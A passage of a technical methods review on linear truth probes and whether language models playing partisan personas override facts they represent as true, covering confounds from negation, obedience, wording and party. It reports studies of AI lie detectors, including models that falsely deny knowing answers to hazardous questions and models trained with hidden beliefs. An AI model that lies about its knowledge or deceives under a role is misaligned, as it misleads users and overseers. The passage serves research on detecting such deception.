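Computing the AUROC doesn't require a threshold, but claiming that the model represents a particular statement as true does. Thresholds transfer poorly between formats. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* applied a probe trained on plain sentences to the same kind of sentences in a chat format. The probe's direction still separated true statements from false ones, but all the scores had shifted, so the paper reports differences between scores instead of their absolute values. A researcher who needs a threshold should set it using uncontroversial statements in the same format as the political ones.

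### A two-dimensional example

An invented example with two numbers per statement is enough to show how the methods differ. The first number goes up by 1 if the statement is true and down by 1 if it is false. Both numbers go up by 2 if the statement is about a famous city and down by 2 if it is about an obscure one.

| Statement | Activations | Score, difference of means | Score, logistic regression |
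|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | (3, 2) | 6 | 1 |
| Maputo is in Mozambique (true) | (−1, −2) | −2 | 1 |
| Paris is in Spain (false) | (1, 2) | 2 | −1 |
| Maputo is in Chile (false) | (−3, −2) | −6 | −1 |

The true statements average (1, 0) and the false ones (−1, 0), so *θ* = (2, 0). The overall average is (0, 0), so nothing needs subtracting. The score for "Paris is in France" is 2 × 3 + 0 × 2 = 6, which gives a probability of 99.8%. But "Paris is in Spain" scores 2, and the true statement about Maputo scores −2. With a threshold of zero, the probe classifies both statements about Paris as true and both statements about Maputo as false. This happens because *θ* is the direction in which truth moves the activations, but fame moves them further along that direction.

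Logistic regression learns the direction (1, −1), which subtracts the second number from the first. Fame changes both numbers equally and cancels out, so the probe classifies all four statements correctly.

This works only if fame alone changes the second number. Suppose a chat format adds 4 to it. A true statement about a moderately famous city is then at (1, 4). Logistic regression scores it 1 − 4 = −3 and classifies it as false, while the difference of means scores it 2 and classifies it as true.

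Marks and Tegmark describe this weakness of logistic regression, and give a correction to the difference of means that cancels features like fame when the new statements resemble the training ones. In their experiments, the difference of means was about as accurate as other probes on new topics, and altering the model's activations along its direction changed the output more than doing so along the other probes' directions. It makes sense to train both kinds of probe, because if they disagree about the political statements, some feature other than truth is probably affecting at least one of them.

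### Why a truth direction might form

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* that a model trained only to predict text learns to separate true statements from false ones because true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to go on to claim that the Earth is flat, so a model that represents the first claim as false can better predict the second.

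They built a small artificial world to test this. Each training example has four items, such as France, Paris, Churchill, British. With probability ρ, both answers (here Paris and British) are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that notices whether the first answer is correct knows what to expect of the second. When there are many possible answers, this saves it

−ρ log<sub>2</sub> ρ − (1 − ρ) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − ρ)

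bits of prediction error per example. The saving is 1 bit when half the examples are correct and only 0.08 bits when 99% are.

Even at 99%, a small model developed a truth direction. It memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches of training examples, and the separation between true and false appeared abruptly after about 7,500. Ravfogel and colleagues traced how this worked in a simplified version of the model. The model compares the answer it has stored with the one it has just read. If they match, they largely cancel, which leaves smaller activations than a mismatch does. A later step rescales all activations to the same overall size, which turns this difference into a direction and makes the model more confident in its next answer after a true statement.

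Llama 3 shows some of the same behaviour. It was about 4.6 times less likely to complete a fact correctly after false sentences than after true ones. Moving its activations in the direction from false to true tended to raise the probability of a correct completion, even after false sentences.

The evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weaker. Ravfogel and colleagues used 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled about 2% of the events as certainly false. Two events from the same article were both labelled false about twice as often as chance would predict. But such annotations record whether an article presents an event as having happened. If an article correctly reported that a strike did not take place, the strike would be labelled false even though the article made no false claim.

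If this account is right, it gives two reasons for caution with political statements. First, partisan claims also occur together. A page with one Democratic talking point probably contains others, so the same pressure should produce a partisan direction alongside the truth direction. Second, "true" in the artificial world means the answer that usually follows a given subject in the training data, so a falsehood that people repeat more often than the correct figure might end up on the true side.

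### Negation, plausibility and obedience

The first serious fault found in truth probes was that they failed on negated statements. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained probes on statements without negations and got 81–83% accuracy on scientific facts, a topic held out of training. On negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy was 37–41%, worse than guessing. It rose only to 53–60% when they added the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data.

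Bürger and colleagues explain this with two directions. They approximate the activations of a statement as

*h* ≈ *μ*<sub>topic</sub> + *τ* *t*<sub>G</sub> + *τp* *t*<sub>P</sub>,

where *τ* is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and *p* is 1 for statements without "not" and −1 for statements with it. The general truth direction *t*<sub>G</sub> works the same way for both kinds of statement, while *t*<sub>P</sub> reverses when the statement is negated.

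Suppose *t*<sub>G</sub> = (1, 0) and *t*<sub>P</sub> = (0, 2). For statements without negation, the step from the middle to the true side is (1, 2), and a probe trained only on such statements will learn that direction. For negated statements, the step to the true side is (1, −2), which the probe scores as 1 × 1 + 2 × (−2) = −3, so it classifies true negated statements as false. If the training set has equally many statements of both kinds, *t*<sub>P</sub> averages out. Bürger and colleagues' estimate of *t*<sub>G</sub> separated true from false statements of both kinds with an AUROC of 0.98.

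Negated statements also help distinguish truth from plausibility. "The city of Paris is in" makes "France" a likely next word, so a probe might respond to how predictable the sentence is. After "The city of Paris is not in", "France" is still the most likely country, but it makes the statement false. For one model, Marks and Tegmark found that truth and probability correlated at 0.85 on plain statements about cities and −0.63 on negated ones. A probe that works on both kinds can't be responding to probability alone. Marks and Tegmark also tested probes trained on text that makes no factual claims but ends with a likely or an unlikely word.

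Probes can also track whether an answer follows instructions instead of whether it is true. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) gave models problems such as 7 + 6 and told them to put the answer in square brackets. The correct answer, such as "(13)", broke the instruction, while the incorrect one, such as "[11]", followed it. On a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, all but one of the earlier probes had an AUROC below 0.4, so they tended to rate the wrong answer as more truthful. The remaining probe did well on this test but ranked answers in exactly the wrong order on another. Adding training questions in which the prompt calls for the wrong answer fixed the problem.

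This confusion would be serious in a test with personas. If the prompt tells the model to answer as a Democrat, "unemployment rose" may be the obedient answer even when it is false. A probe that partly measures obedience would rate that answer as true, so it would look like a sincere error.

### Layer, task and surrounding text

Poulis and colleagues trained probes at every layer of a 32-layer Llama model with 8 billion parameters. A probe trained on plain statements about cities was nearly perfect on other such statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, the same probe had an AUROC of about 0 between layers 4 and 10, and did well only from the middle layers onwards. Bürger and colleagues' two directions were about equally strong at layer 12, and the general one dominated after that. Poulis and colleagues conclude that layer 12 marks a transition in the model's processing. A researcher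 who chose the earliest layer with excellent accuracy on plain statements would have picked a probe that fails on negated ones.

The probes also performed poorly on statements that require several steps. One task used claims such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on the longer lists, while a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. The activations therefore contained some information about truth, but along a different direction from the one the first probe had learned. Probes trained on simple sums were also less accurate on sums with two or three operations.

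The political facts used to test the probe should be as simple as the facts it was trained on. To judge "Unemployment was lower in 1988 than in 1980", the model must retrieve two figures and compare them. It needs only one figure to judge "The US unemployment rate in 1988 was 5.5%", so if the probe fails on that statement, the difficulty of the task is less likely to be the cause.

Asking the model to judge a statement also changes the truth directions. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement, the new directions for simple facts were almost at right angles to the original ones in the early and middle layers. The original probes performed much worse at some layers. A probe trained on bare statements may therefore fail on questions, even when the model represents every answer correctly.

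Irrelevant text can also change a probe's output. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, put a premise before a statement and measured how much it changed the probability the probe gave the statement. They then replaced the premise with an unrelated one or with random characters, neither of which should affect whether the statement is true. For probes trained on statements without premises, the irrelevant text typically changed the probability by 0.7 to 1.2 times as much as the real premise did. Training with premises present reduced this to between 0.4 and 0.8. One logistic regression probe was 93% accurate on school science questions, yet random characters changed its output about as much as relevant information did.

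A persona prompt is also text that comes before the statement, so probe readings need the same non-political persona and meaningless text of the same length as controls.

### False and honest answers in the same words

A probe that separates lies from honest answers may be detecting differences in their wording. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) examined this in a benchmark where models falsely deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions. Of one Llama model's 139 lies, 125 were denials of knowledge, while most of its honest answers were not. Flagging every denial as a lie gave an AUROC of 0.916 without using any activations.

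They therefore kept only the replies that were exactly "I do not know the answer." For Llama, 78 of these were lies and 112 were honest. They scored the replies with persona directions and a knowledge direction. A persona direction is the difference between a model's average activations when it plays deceptive roles and when it plays honest ones. To get the knowledge direction, they wrote 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. They put the same denials after every question and subtracted one group's average activations from the other's.

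For comparison, they scored the same replies with 1,000 random directions. The lies and the honest denials answered different questions, so a random direction could separate them by topic. If the two groups could differ only in truth, the random directions would all score near 0.5. The table gives the 97.5th percentile of the random directions' AUROCs. For Qwen and Gemma, Al Zami and colleagues had to assemble comparable sets of replies themselves.

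| AUROC on matching denials | Llama | Mistral | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper limit for random directions | 0.733 | 0.755 | 0.584 | 0.622 |
| Highest-scoring persona direction | 0.721 | 0.784 | 0.550 | 0.624 |
| Knowledge direction | 0.793 | 0.840 | 0.602 | 0.585 |

A score of 0.721 for Llama would look like modest success without the first row. The persona directions clearly beat the random ones only on Mistral. The knowledge direction clearly beat them on Llama and Mistral, narrowly on Qwen, and not on Gemma, where there were only 34 lies. Even the Llama result is uncertain, because its 95% confidence interval begins at 0.728. A text classifier could also distinguish the questions the model could answer from those it couldn't 95% of the time, so the knowledge direction may partly reflect the kind of question.

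The same study shows that a good AUROC doesn't guarantee a usable threshold. A conventional probe had an AUROC of 0.936 on all of Llama's answers to the hazardous questions. But with a threshold that flagged 1% of the model's answers to ordinary requests, it flagged none of the 139 lies.

A researcher can adapt this design to political questions. The model might falsely answer "It rose" to several questions about economic trends. The baseline checks would show that the model has learned the correct answer to some of them and apparently not to others. If the probe gives the false answers the same scores in both groups, it provides no evidence that any of them is an override. If it separates the groups better than nearly all random directions do, it is probably detecting something beyond the wording, though the researcher still has to rule out differences in topic.

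### Why accuracy does not establish belief

Levinstein and Herrmann argue that even a very accurate probe may have learned the wrong property. Researchers can train and test a probe only on statements they can label with confidence. Among these statements, being true coincides almost perfectly with being commonly believed, easy to verify online, socially acceptable to assert, and found in textbooks. A probe that had learned any one of these properties instead of truth would pass the usual tests.

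Truth, common belief and social acceptability often diverge on political statements. Many people believe false things about unemployment, and a true statement about crime or immigration may be unwelcome in some company. More training data helps only up to a point, because researchers can't label some statements at all. Levinstein and Herrmann give the example "If the minimum wage is raised to $15 an hour, unemployment will increase." Survey data offer a partial check on which property a probe reads. If more people believe a falsehood than believe the correct answer, a probe for common belief should rate the falsehood higher, while a probe for truth should not.

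Their other objection is that a model may not use the information in its activations. They imagine a forecaster whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. The forecaster reverses whatever the uncle predicts and does very well, but the uncle neither believes these forecasts nor invests according to them. Similarly, a probe could extract accurate judgements from a model that neither believes them nor acts on them.

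They count a pattern of activations as representing truth only if it carries information about truth, the model uses it, and it can be wrong. A probe's accuracy supports only the first of these conditions.

Researchers test whether the model uses the direction by changing the activations. Schouten and colleagues moved a premise towards the false side of the direction they had found and checked how the model then represented a statement that followed from it. The statement's probability fell by at most about 10 percentage points. This suggests that the model uses the direction, but that most of its judgement comes from elsewhere or persists despite the change. The natural test for overrides is to move the activations towards the true side just before the model answers under a persona and check whether it gives the right unemployment figure again. Moving the activations by the same amount in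 random directions should have no such effect.

Testing the third condition requires facts that the model gets wrong. If a model consistently gives the wrong date for a treaty under every neutral wording, a probe for what the model represents as true should score that date higher than the correct one. If the probe scores the correct date higher, either the model encodes the correct answer but never outputs it, as Gekhman and colleagues found for some facts, or the probe has learned something other than what the model represents as true.

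Current probes do poorly when researchers check them against other evidence of what a model believes. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested lie detectors on 13 models trained to have hidden beliefs, which showed in their written reasoning. Activation-based detectors did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

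### Extra checks for political statements

Training a probe only on uncontroversial statements keeps partisanship out of the training labels. *Persona Perspectives* (2026) does this, then applies the probe to the 360 controversial statements mentioned earlier. The labels on those statements are only predictions of which side would endorse each one, so they can't show whether the probe is accurate on political facts. Testing that accuracy requires political statements with known answers, chosen so that truth doesn't correlate with party.

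The invented table below shows why. The probe in it responds only to party, and calls a statement true whenever it favours Democrats.

| Type of statement | Unbalanced set | Probe correct | Balanced set | Probe correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, favours Democrats | 40 | 40 | 25 | 25 |
| False, favours Democrats | 10 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| True, favours Republicans | 10 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| False, favours Republicans | 40 | 40 | 25 | 25 |
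| Total | 100 | 80 | 100 | 50 |

This probe has no information about truth, yet it scores 80% on political facts, which would look respectable for a probe trained on statements about cities. On the balanced set, its accuracy falls to chance.

A balanced set needs facts that favour Democrats as well as facts that favour Republicans. Adding negated statements isn't enough, because negating a statement changes both its truth and the party it favours. For example, "Unemployment rose between 1980 and 1988" is false and favours Democrats, while its negation is true and favours Republicans, so truth stays tied to party. Statements about the fall in the budget deficit under Clinton would help offset this, because the true version favours Democrats and the false version favours Republicans.

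The researcher should also calculate the AUROC separately for statements that favour each party. A probe that responds only to party will score 0.5 on both sides, however unbalanced the set is. If a probe scores 0.95 on one side and 0.6 on the other, an apparent override on the weaker side is very weak evidence of a real one.

A probe can separate true from false statements well on each political side and still misclassify many of them, because the party a statement favours can also shift its score. Suppose truth adds 1 to a statement's score and falsehood subtracts 1, while favouring Democrats adds 2 and favouring Republicans subtracts 2. Among statements that favour Democrats, true ones score 3 and false ones score 1. Among those that favour Republicans, true ones score −1 and false ones score −3. The AUROC is a perfect 1 on each side, but with a threshold of zero, the probe classifies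 every statement that favours Democrats as true and every statement that favours Republicans as false.

This would distort a search for overrides. The probe would rate the model's false answers as true when they favoured Democrats, making the model seem sincerely mistaken, and as false when they favoured Republicans, making it seem to override its knowledge. The remedy is to report four error rates at a single threshold, covering true and false statements on each side. These rates should be similar.

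A more direct check compares the truth direction with a partisan direction, which researchers can find by training a probe to separate Democratic from Republican text, such as the tweets by members of Congress used in *The Neutral Mask* (2026). The standard measure of overlap is the cosine,

cos(*w*, *v*) = (*w* · *v*) / (|*w*| |*v*|),

where *w* is the truth direction, *v* is the partisan direction and the bars denote length. It is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. In a model with 4,096 activations per word, the cosine of two random directions is typically within about 0.03 of zero.

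Even a small cosine between the truth and partisan directions can distort the truth score. Suppose true and false statements differ by 2 units along the truth direction, and Democratic and Republican statements differ by 20 units along the partisan one. With a cosine of 0.1, party alone moves the truth score by 2 units, as much as truth does. The shift itself is therefore worth measuring, by comparing the average truth scores of Democratic and Republican statements that are equally true.

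The researcher can then remove the overlap and score the statements again. If *v* has length 1, the corrected truth direction is *w* − (*w* · *v*)*v*. Al Zami and colleagues did the same with a direction for the wording of a denial. Removing it cut the knowledge direction's AUROC from 0.865 to 0.349 on all the answers to hazardous questions, so that result had depended heavily on wording. The AUROC changed by only 0.001 on the identically worded replies. But the correction removes only the part of partisanship that the chosen direction captures, and a direction learned from tweets may miss some of what makes a statistic welcome to one party.

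Some methods look for truth without using labels, which might help with disputed subjects. The best known, contrast-consistent search, looks for a direction that gives one statement in each opposing pair a high probability and the other a low one, with the two adding up to 1. Truth satisfies this condition, but so do other properties. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on simple facts, its accuracy was between 50% and 57%, and the probes had mostly learned which statement contained a negation. In a set of opposing political claims where one claim in each pair favours Democrats and the other favours Republicans, party also satisfies the condition. Researchers have proposed ways to stop probes from learning such prominent features instead of truth, but *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested one and reports that it did not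 appreciably improve accuracy.

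## What a persona does to the probe's reading

A researcher can look for overrides under a persona by training a truth probe on text with no persona, then applying it while the model plays a partisan. If the model asserts "Unemployment rose between 1980 and 1988" while playing a Democrat, and the probe rates the statement as false, the model seems to represent the correct answer while giving the false one. This inference only works if the probe measures the same thing with and without the persona, and several experiments suggest that it may not.

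### One probe under two political personas

In *Persona Perspectives*, Austin Kozlowski, Avital Mintz and Madison Lee tested this with political personas. They took 1,149 Wikipedia articles on uncontroversial subjects and had a language model write four well-known facts from each, plus a false version of each fact, changed as little as possible. In one pair, *2001: A Space Odyssey* is a science fiction film in the true statement and a romantic comedy in the false one. They trained probes on these statements with no persona, holding out 230 of the articles for testing. The probes used the activations at the end of the prompt, just before the model responded.

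Three kinds of probe on Llama 3.1 8B classified 94% to 99% of the held-out statements correctly. One was a logistic regression on all 4,096 activations. Another used eight features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations into more specific components. The third combined the model's representations of words such as "accurate" and "mistaken", which makes it harder for the probe to learn an accidental difference between the true and false training statements.

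The researchers then told the model to respond as an American liberal Democrat or an American conservative Republican. Accuracy on ordinary facts stayed high under both personas, except that the sparse-autoencoder probe's accuracy fell from 97% to 88% under the conservative persona.

The results were very different for 360 statements on 12 controversial topics, such as election integrity, climate change and COVID-19. With no persona, the logistic regression probe gave the liberal statements a median probability of 86% of being true. This rose to 98% under the liberal persona. Under the conservative persona, all three probes put the liberal statements well below 50%. Conservative statements scored higher under the conservative persona than under the liberal one, though many still scored as false. This matched the model's answers, since it rarely denied climate change even under the conservative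 persona.

Kozlowski and colleagues repeated the test with two of the probes on seven more models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters. The gap between the personas was close to zero in the early layers and appeared roughly 40–50% of the way through the model. The only significant shift in the wrong direction came from one probe on Gemma 3 4B, the smallest model. Schouten and colleagues found that irrelevant text can also move a probe, but that wouldn't explain why two nearly identical prompts move it in opposite directions.

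The experiment's main weakness is that its labels only predict which side would endorse each controversial statement. The results therefore show that the ratings move with the persona, but not whether they move away from the truth. When a conservative persona lowers the score of a liberal statement, the probe becomes less accurate if the statement is true and more accurate if it is false. The experiment also didn't establish which of the disputed facts the model knew.

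The probes' stability on ordinary facts is also only limited evidence that they track truth. Liberals and conservatives agree that *2001* is a science fiction film, so a probe for truth and a probe for what the speaker would say should both rate that statement as true. The two probes' readings would differ only on facts that one party tends to get wrong.

Another of the paper's findings may help explain why the ratings move. Kozlowski and colleagues measured where about 9,500 common words fell along a liberal–conservative direction and a good–bad direction. With no persona, the two positions were essentially uncorrelated (0.02). With a persona, words on that persona's political side also tended to fall on the "good" side (a correlation of 0.75 for the liberal persona and 0.79 for the conservative one). If a truth probe responds even slightly to approval, switching personas would change its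 scores for partisan claims even if what the model represents as true stayed the same.

### Opposite day

A conversation can reverse a probe completely. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, gave Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, yes-or-no questions with each of the two possible answers already filled in. They read the probe at the word "Yes" or "No" and added up the results as

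margin = sum over all questions of (score of the correct answer − score of the wrong answer).

The margin is positive if the probe favours correct answers and negative if it favours wrong ones. A probe trained on ordinary questions with no conversation had a clearly positive margin on new questions. The margin became negative when the researchers added a short exchange in which the user declares "opposite day" and the model gives two absurd answers, such as that the Fortune 500 companies are all based in Antarctica. The model's accuracy on general facts also fell from 99.0% to 11.8%, so the probe's scores had reversed along with the model's answers.

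Lampinen and colleagues suspected that the probe had learned to identify the answer the model treated as appropriate, which in an ordinary conversation is also the true one. They trained a new probe on questions with and without the opposite-day exchange, labelling the factual answer as factual in both cases. To do well, this probe had to ignore whether the model was playing opposite day.

The researchers then tested the new probe after two longer conversations. In one, an AI system discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. Gemma had not written either conversation, but the researchers presented the AI system's lines as Gemma's own.

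| Gemma's accuracy | No conversation | After the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% in both cases |
| Questions about its consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% |
| Questions about chakras | 77.8% | 0% |

The new probe's margin stayed positive for general facts and became negative for questions about the topic of the conversation. Training the probe to be robust to opposite day did not prevent these reversals. The chakras result is more convincing, because the correct answers to questions about a model's consciousness are open to dispute.

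The probe seems to respond to the role the model is playing. In conversations where two AI systems argued about whether they were conscious, the scores swung back and forth depending on which was speaking. A science fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun barely moved the scores, and a story about a language model becoming conscious moved them only somewhat. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the model is playing a part and that its underlying knowledge hasn't changed. The shifts in score were weaker in a 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and mostly absent in a 4-billion-parameter one. A partisan persona resembles the conversations more than the stories, because it makes the model the speaker.

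The researchers also steered the model by changing its activations just before it answered, along a direction that normally made "yes" more likely. This worked as usual after the consciousness conversation, but after the chakras conversation it made "no" more likely. This is a problem for the test that pushes activations towards the true side under a persona. If the push doesn't bring back the right unemployment figure, the reason may be that it has a different effect in that context. Researchers should at least check first that the push works on ordinary facts under the same persona.

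### Historical personas that barely move the probe

The results in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* suggest the opposite. Benjamin Sturgeon, David Africa and Sid Black gave Llama 3.3 70B 15 historical personas, including Charles Darwin. For each persona, they used 120 false statements that the person would probably have believed, such as that a "luminiferous aether" carries light, and 120 false statements on the same topics that the person would have rejected. Both sets are false today, so if a persona shifts the probe's reading more for one set than for the other, a difference in truth can't be the reason.

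With only a prompt, the model took on the persona's identity in every test. The probe's scores for falsehoods the person would have believed rose slightly relative to its scores for other falsehoods, but stayed on the false side. Even training the model on 300 answers written in character raised the scores of the believed falsehoods by only 0.05, to 0.43, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. When challenged, the model defended the believed falsehoods 14% of the time.

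A more intensive method, which trained the model on a written account of the character's worldview, raised the scores by 0.12. The model then defended the falsehoods 62% of the time. Sturgeon and colleagues also trained a separate probe to distinguish the falsehoods a persona would endorse from the ones it would reject. This second probe's direction was nearly perpendicular to the truth direction, so the truth probe was probably not just measuring endorsement.

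The subject matter could explain why these scores moved so much less than the political ones. Almost everything written recently about the aether treats it as a mistake, but plenty of recent text asserts each side's view of voter fraud, so the model may have no settled representation of that topic for a persona to compete with. The researchers also read their probes at different points, Sturgeon and colleagues at the end of the statement and Kozlowski and colleagues just before the answer. Running both sets of statements through both procedures would show which difference matters.

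### Is the claim true within the role?

The model might represent a claim as true according to the character it is playing. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) expect models to have features for the beliefs of different political groups, because those features help predict internet text. They found that a probe can pick up a character's opinion instead of the truth.

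They studied methods that look for truth without labels, including contrast-consistent search. If *p*<sup>+</sup> and *p*<sup>−</sup> are the probabilities that the probe gives to the "yes" and "no" versions of a question, this method tries to make the following quantity as small as possible across all questions:

(*p*<sup>+</sup> − (1 − *p*<sup>−</sup>))² + min(*p*<sup>+</sup>, *p*<sup>−</sup>)².

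A probe can reach zero loss by tracking any property *h* that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, such as whether a typical Republican would say yes. If *p*<sup>+</sup> = *h* and *p*<sup>−</sup> = 1 − *h*, the first term is (*h* − *h*)² = 0, and the second term is 0 because one of the two probabilities is always 0. A probe for Republican opinion therefore meets the method's criteria as well as a probe for truth would.

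Farquhar and colleagues described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, then added either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random, to each film review. The probes learned to detect Alice's opinion rather than whether the review was favourable.

In a subtler version, the prompt contained examples in which Alice misclassified texts about companies because she disliked capitalism, but it didn't give her answer to the question being tested. On texts about companies, nearly half of the contrast-consistent probes predicted the wrong answer Alice would have given. These probes differed only in their random starting values. Other unsupervised methods were less affected, and probes trained on labelled examples worked well throughout. Farquhar and colleagues warn that in the film-review experiment the probe may only have detected whether the word Alice used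 matched the word in the answer, which wouldn't require any representation of her beliefs.

A model can also represent both a character's belief and the facts. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) describes probes for what a given agent believes. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that covers this line of work, probes on two small models could separately recover a character's false belief and the true state of the world. For example, if someone moves Maxi's chocolate while he is out, the model can represent both where Maxi thinks the chocolate is and where it actually is. A truth probe trained on examples that involve no characters might track either the character's belief or the facts, because nothing in its training would have distinguished them.

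Researchers can test this explanation by asking third-person questions while the persona prompt is still in place. For example, they could tell the model to respond as a Democrat, then ask separately what official statistics show about unemployment between 1980 and 1988 and what the persona would say about it. If the model represents truth relative to a point of view, the probe's score for "unemployment rose" should be low for the question about statistics and high for the question about the persona. *Ask WhAI* (2025) used a similar contrast with an AI agent playing a cautious paediatrician. The agent's answers as a narrator differed strikingly from its answers in character, and the paper recommends collecting both.

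However, third-person questions change both the point of view and the answer the model is about to give, so a probe that only predicted the answer would give the same result.

### Is the probe reading the coming answer?

A model without a persona usually affirms true statements and denies false ones. A probe trained in that setting might detect whether a statement is true or whether the model is about to say yes, and the training data doesn't show which. The risk that it detects the upcoming answer instead of truth is greatest just before the model answers, where the activations directly determine its first word.

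| | What changed | Where the probe was read | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kozlowski and colleagues | Political persona | Just before the answer | Controversial claims moved with the persona |
| Lampinen and colleagues | Conversation | At the supplied "Yes" or "No" | Claims on the topic reversed |
| Sturgeon and colleagues | Historical persona | End of the statement | Falsehoods stayed on the false side |

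In the political and conversational experiments, the probe's scores mostly changed where the model's answers changed. After the chakras conversation, for example, the scores and answers both reversed on chakras but stayed much the same on general facts. We would expect this if the probe's scores reflect the answer the model is about to give. Lampinen and colleagues' experiments supplied the answer in advance, but the probe could still have detected whether the model would have given it.

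In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained Bob. In one arithmetic task, the models learned to accept a sum under Bob's name only if its first digit was one too high. The researchers trained probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. In the middle layers, the probes' readings usually matched the correct answer even though the model gave Bob's, but in later layers they sometimes matched Bob's.

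Mallen and colleagues therefore suggest using the earliest layer at which the probe achieves at least 95% of its best improvement over chance. If its best AUROC is 0.98 and chance is 0.5, the probe must reach 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.48 = 0.956 at that layer. Poulis and colleagues' results show that this rule is risky if the training set has no negated statements. Using an earlier layer may not solve the problem with political personas, since the gap in Kozlowski and colleagues' results had already appeared by about the middle of the model.

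A more decisive experiment would make the model's output independent of whether the claim is true. Under the Democratic persona, the researcher could show the model the claim "Unemployment rose between 1980 and 1988" and ask how many words it contains. The answer is six whether or not unemployment rose. If the persona still raises the probe's score for the claim, the model's upcoming answer can't be the cause. If the effect disappears, the probe was probably detecting the upcoming answer, though the model may instead not have assessed the claim, since counting words doesn't require it. To check, the researcher can give the model the same counting task with no persona and see whether the probe still separates true claims from false ones.

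*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on Llama 3.3 70B after telling it to pretend to be a dishonest person. Because the user had asked for false statements, the paper counted those as honest and true statements as lies. A probe that tracked literal truth would therefore have an AUROC near 0, and one that tracked whether the model followed the instruction would have an AUROC near 1. Ordinary truth probes scored about 0.55, so they had largely stopped tracking either.

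### Has the direction moved?

A probe can fail under a persona because the model now represents truth along a different direction. The original probe would then give misleading scores, but a new one could still recover the correct answer.

The models trained on Alice and Bob are the clearest example. When Mallen and colleagues trained a new probe on Bob's prompts, using the correct answers as labels, its AUROC on hard questions was 0.862, compared with 0.867 for the equivalent probe on Alice's prompts. The models kept nearly all of the readable information about the truth while giving Bob's answers. But Bob is much simpler than a partisan. His errors follow a rule that the models learned in brief fine-tuning, while a Republican persona draws on a wide range of training text by and about Republicans.

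Sturgeon and colleagues found a case where the original probe and a new one disagreed. After the more intensive character training, the new probe gave lower scores than before to modern truths that the character would have rejected, but the original probe showed no such drop. The new probe's truth direction had an average cosine similarity of only 0.40 with the original's. The model had also started denying modern truths much more often, so the new probe was probably right.

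Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, tried to measure how far context turns the truth direction. For each statement, they told the model either to support it or to refute it, and subtracted the activations for the false response from those for the true one. Doing this with and without a relevant passage of text gave two vectors, *v*<sub>c</sub> and *v*<sub>n</sub>, and the angle between them is

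*θ* = arccos( (*v*<sub>c</sub> · *v*<sub>n</sub>) / (|*v*<sub>c</sub>| |*v*<sub>n</sub>|) ).

In four models, the vectors were almost at right angles in the early layers and became more similar in the middle ones. In three of them, the vectors diverged again in later layers when the passage contradicted what the model had learned, and also on a set of political claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. In the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B, contradictory passages turned the vector 13 to 22 degrees further than irrelevant text did. A partisan persona might have a similar effect when it conflicts with a fact the model has learned.

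However, the angle doesn't depend on which response is true. Swapping the labels "true" and "false" reverses both vectors and leaves the angle between them unchanged, so Adarsh and colleagues would have got the same angles even if every label had been wrong. They may have measured how context changes the representation of supporting or refuting a claim, which only partly overlaps with truth.

The direct test is to train a new probe on prompts that include personas. To detect overrides, the probe's training answers must be labeled by factual accuracy, whatever the persona. Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all their settings together, and it performed well on every one, including the dishonest-person prompt. But for that prompt they labeled obedient answers as honest, so the probe learned to classify requested falsehoods as honest. It would classify a persona's false answer about unemployment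 the same way.

The probe's training set also needs facts that the personas get wrong. If it contains only statements like the one about *2001*, the probe could again learn what the speaker would say. The researcher should then test the probe on topics and personas left out of training, because a probe trained on enough labelled political facts could learn the answers from the labels. Testing it on facts the model got wrong in the baseline is also useful here.

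*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) trained a separate probe for each of seven personas, to predict which tasks the persona would prefer, and tested it on the other six. The "slacker" probe was the most accurate on its own persona and the least accurate on the others, while the "contrarian" probe was the reverse. Researchers should therefore choose a truth probe by how well it works on personas it wasn't trained on. The probes also transferred between personas even though their directions were only weakly aligned, so a low cosine similarity between an old probe and a new one doesn't show that they measure different things.

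### When the probe and the answer agree

Suppose a model given a Democratic persona wrongly answers that unemployment rose, and the probe classifies that claim as true. The model might still represent the correct answer elsewhere in its activations, because the probe measures only one direction, at one layer and one position in the text. The probe's result is therefore not enough to conclude that the model is sincerely mistaken.

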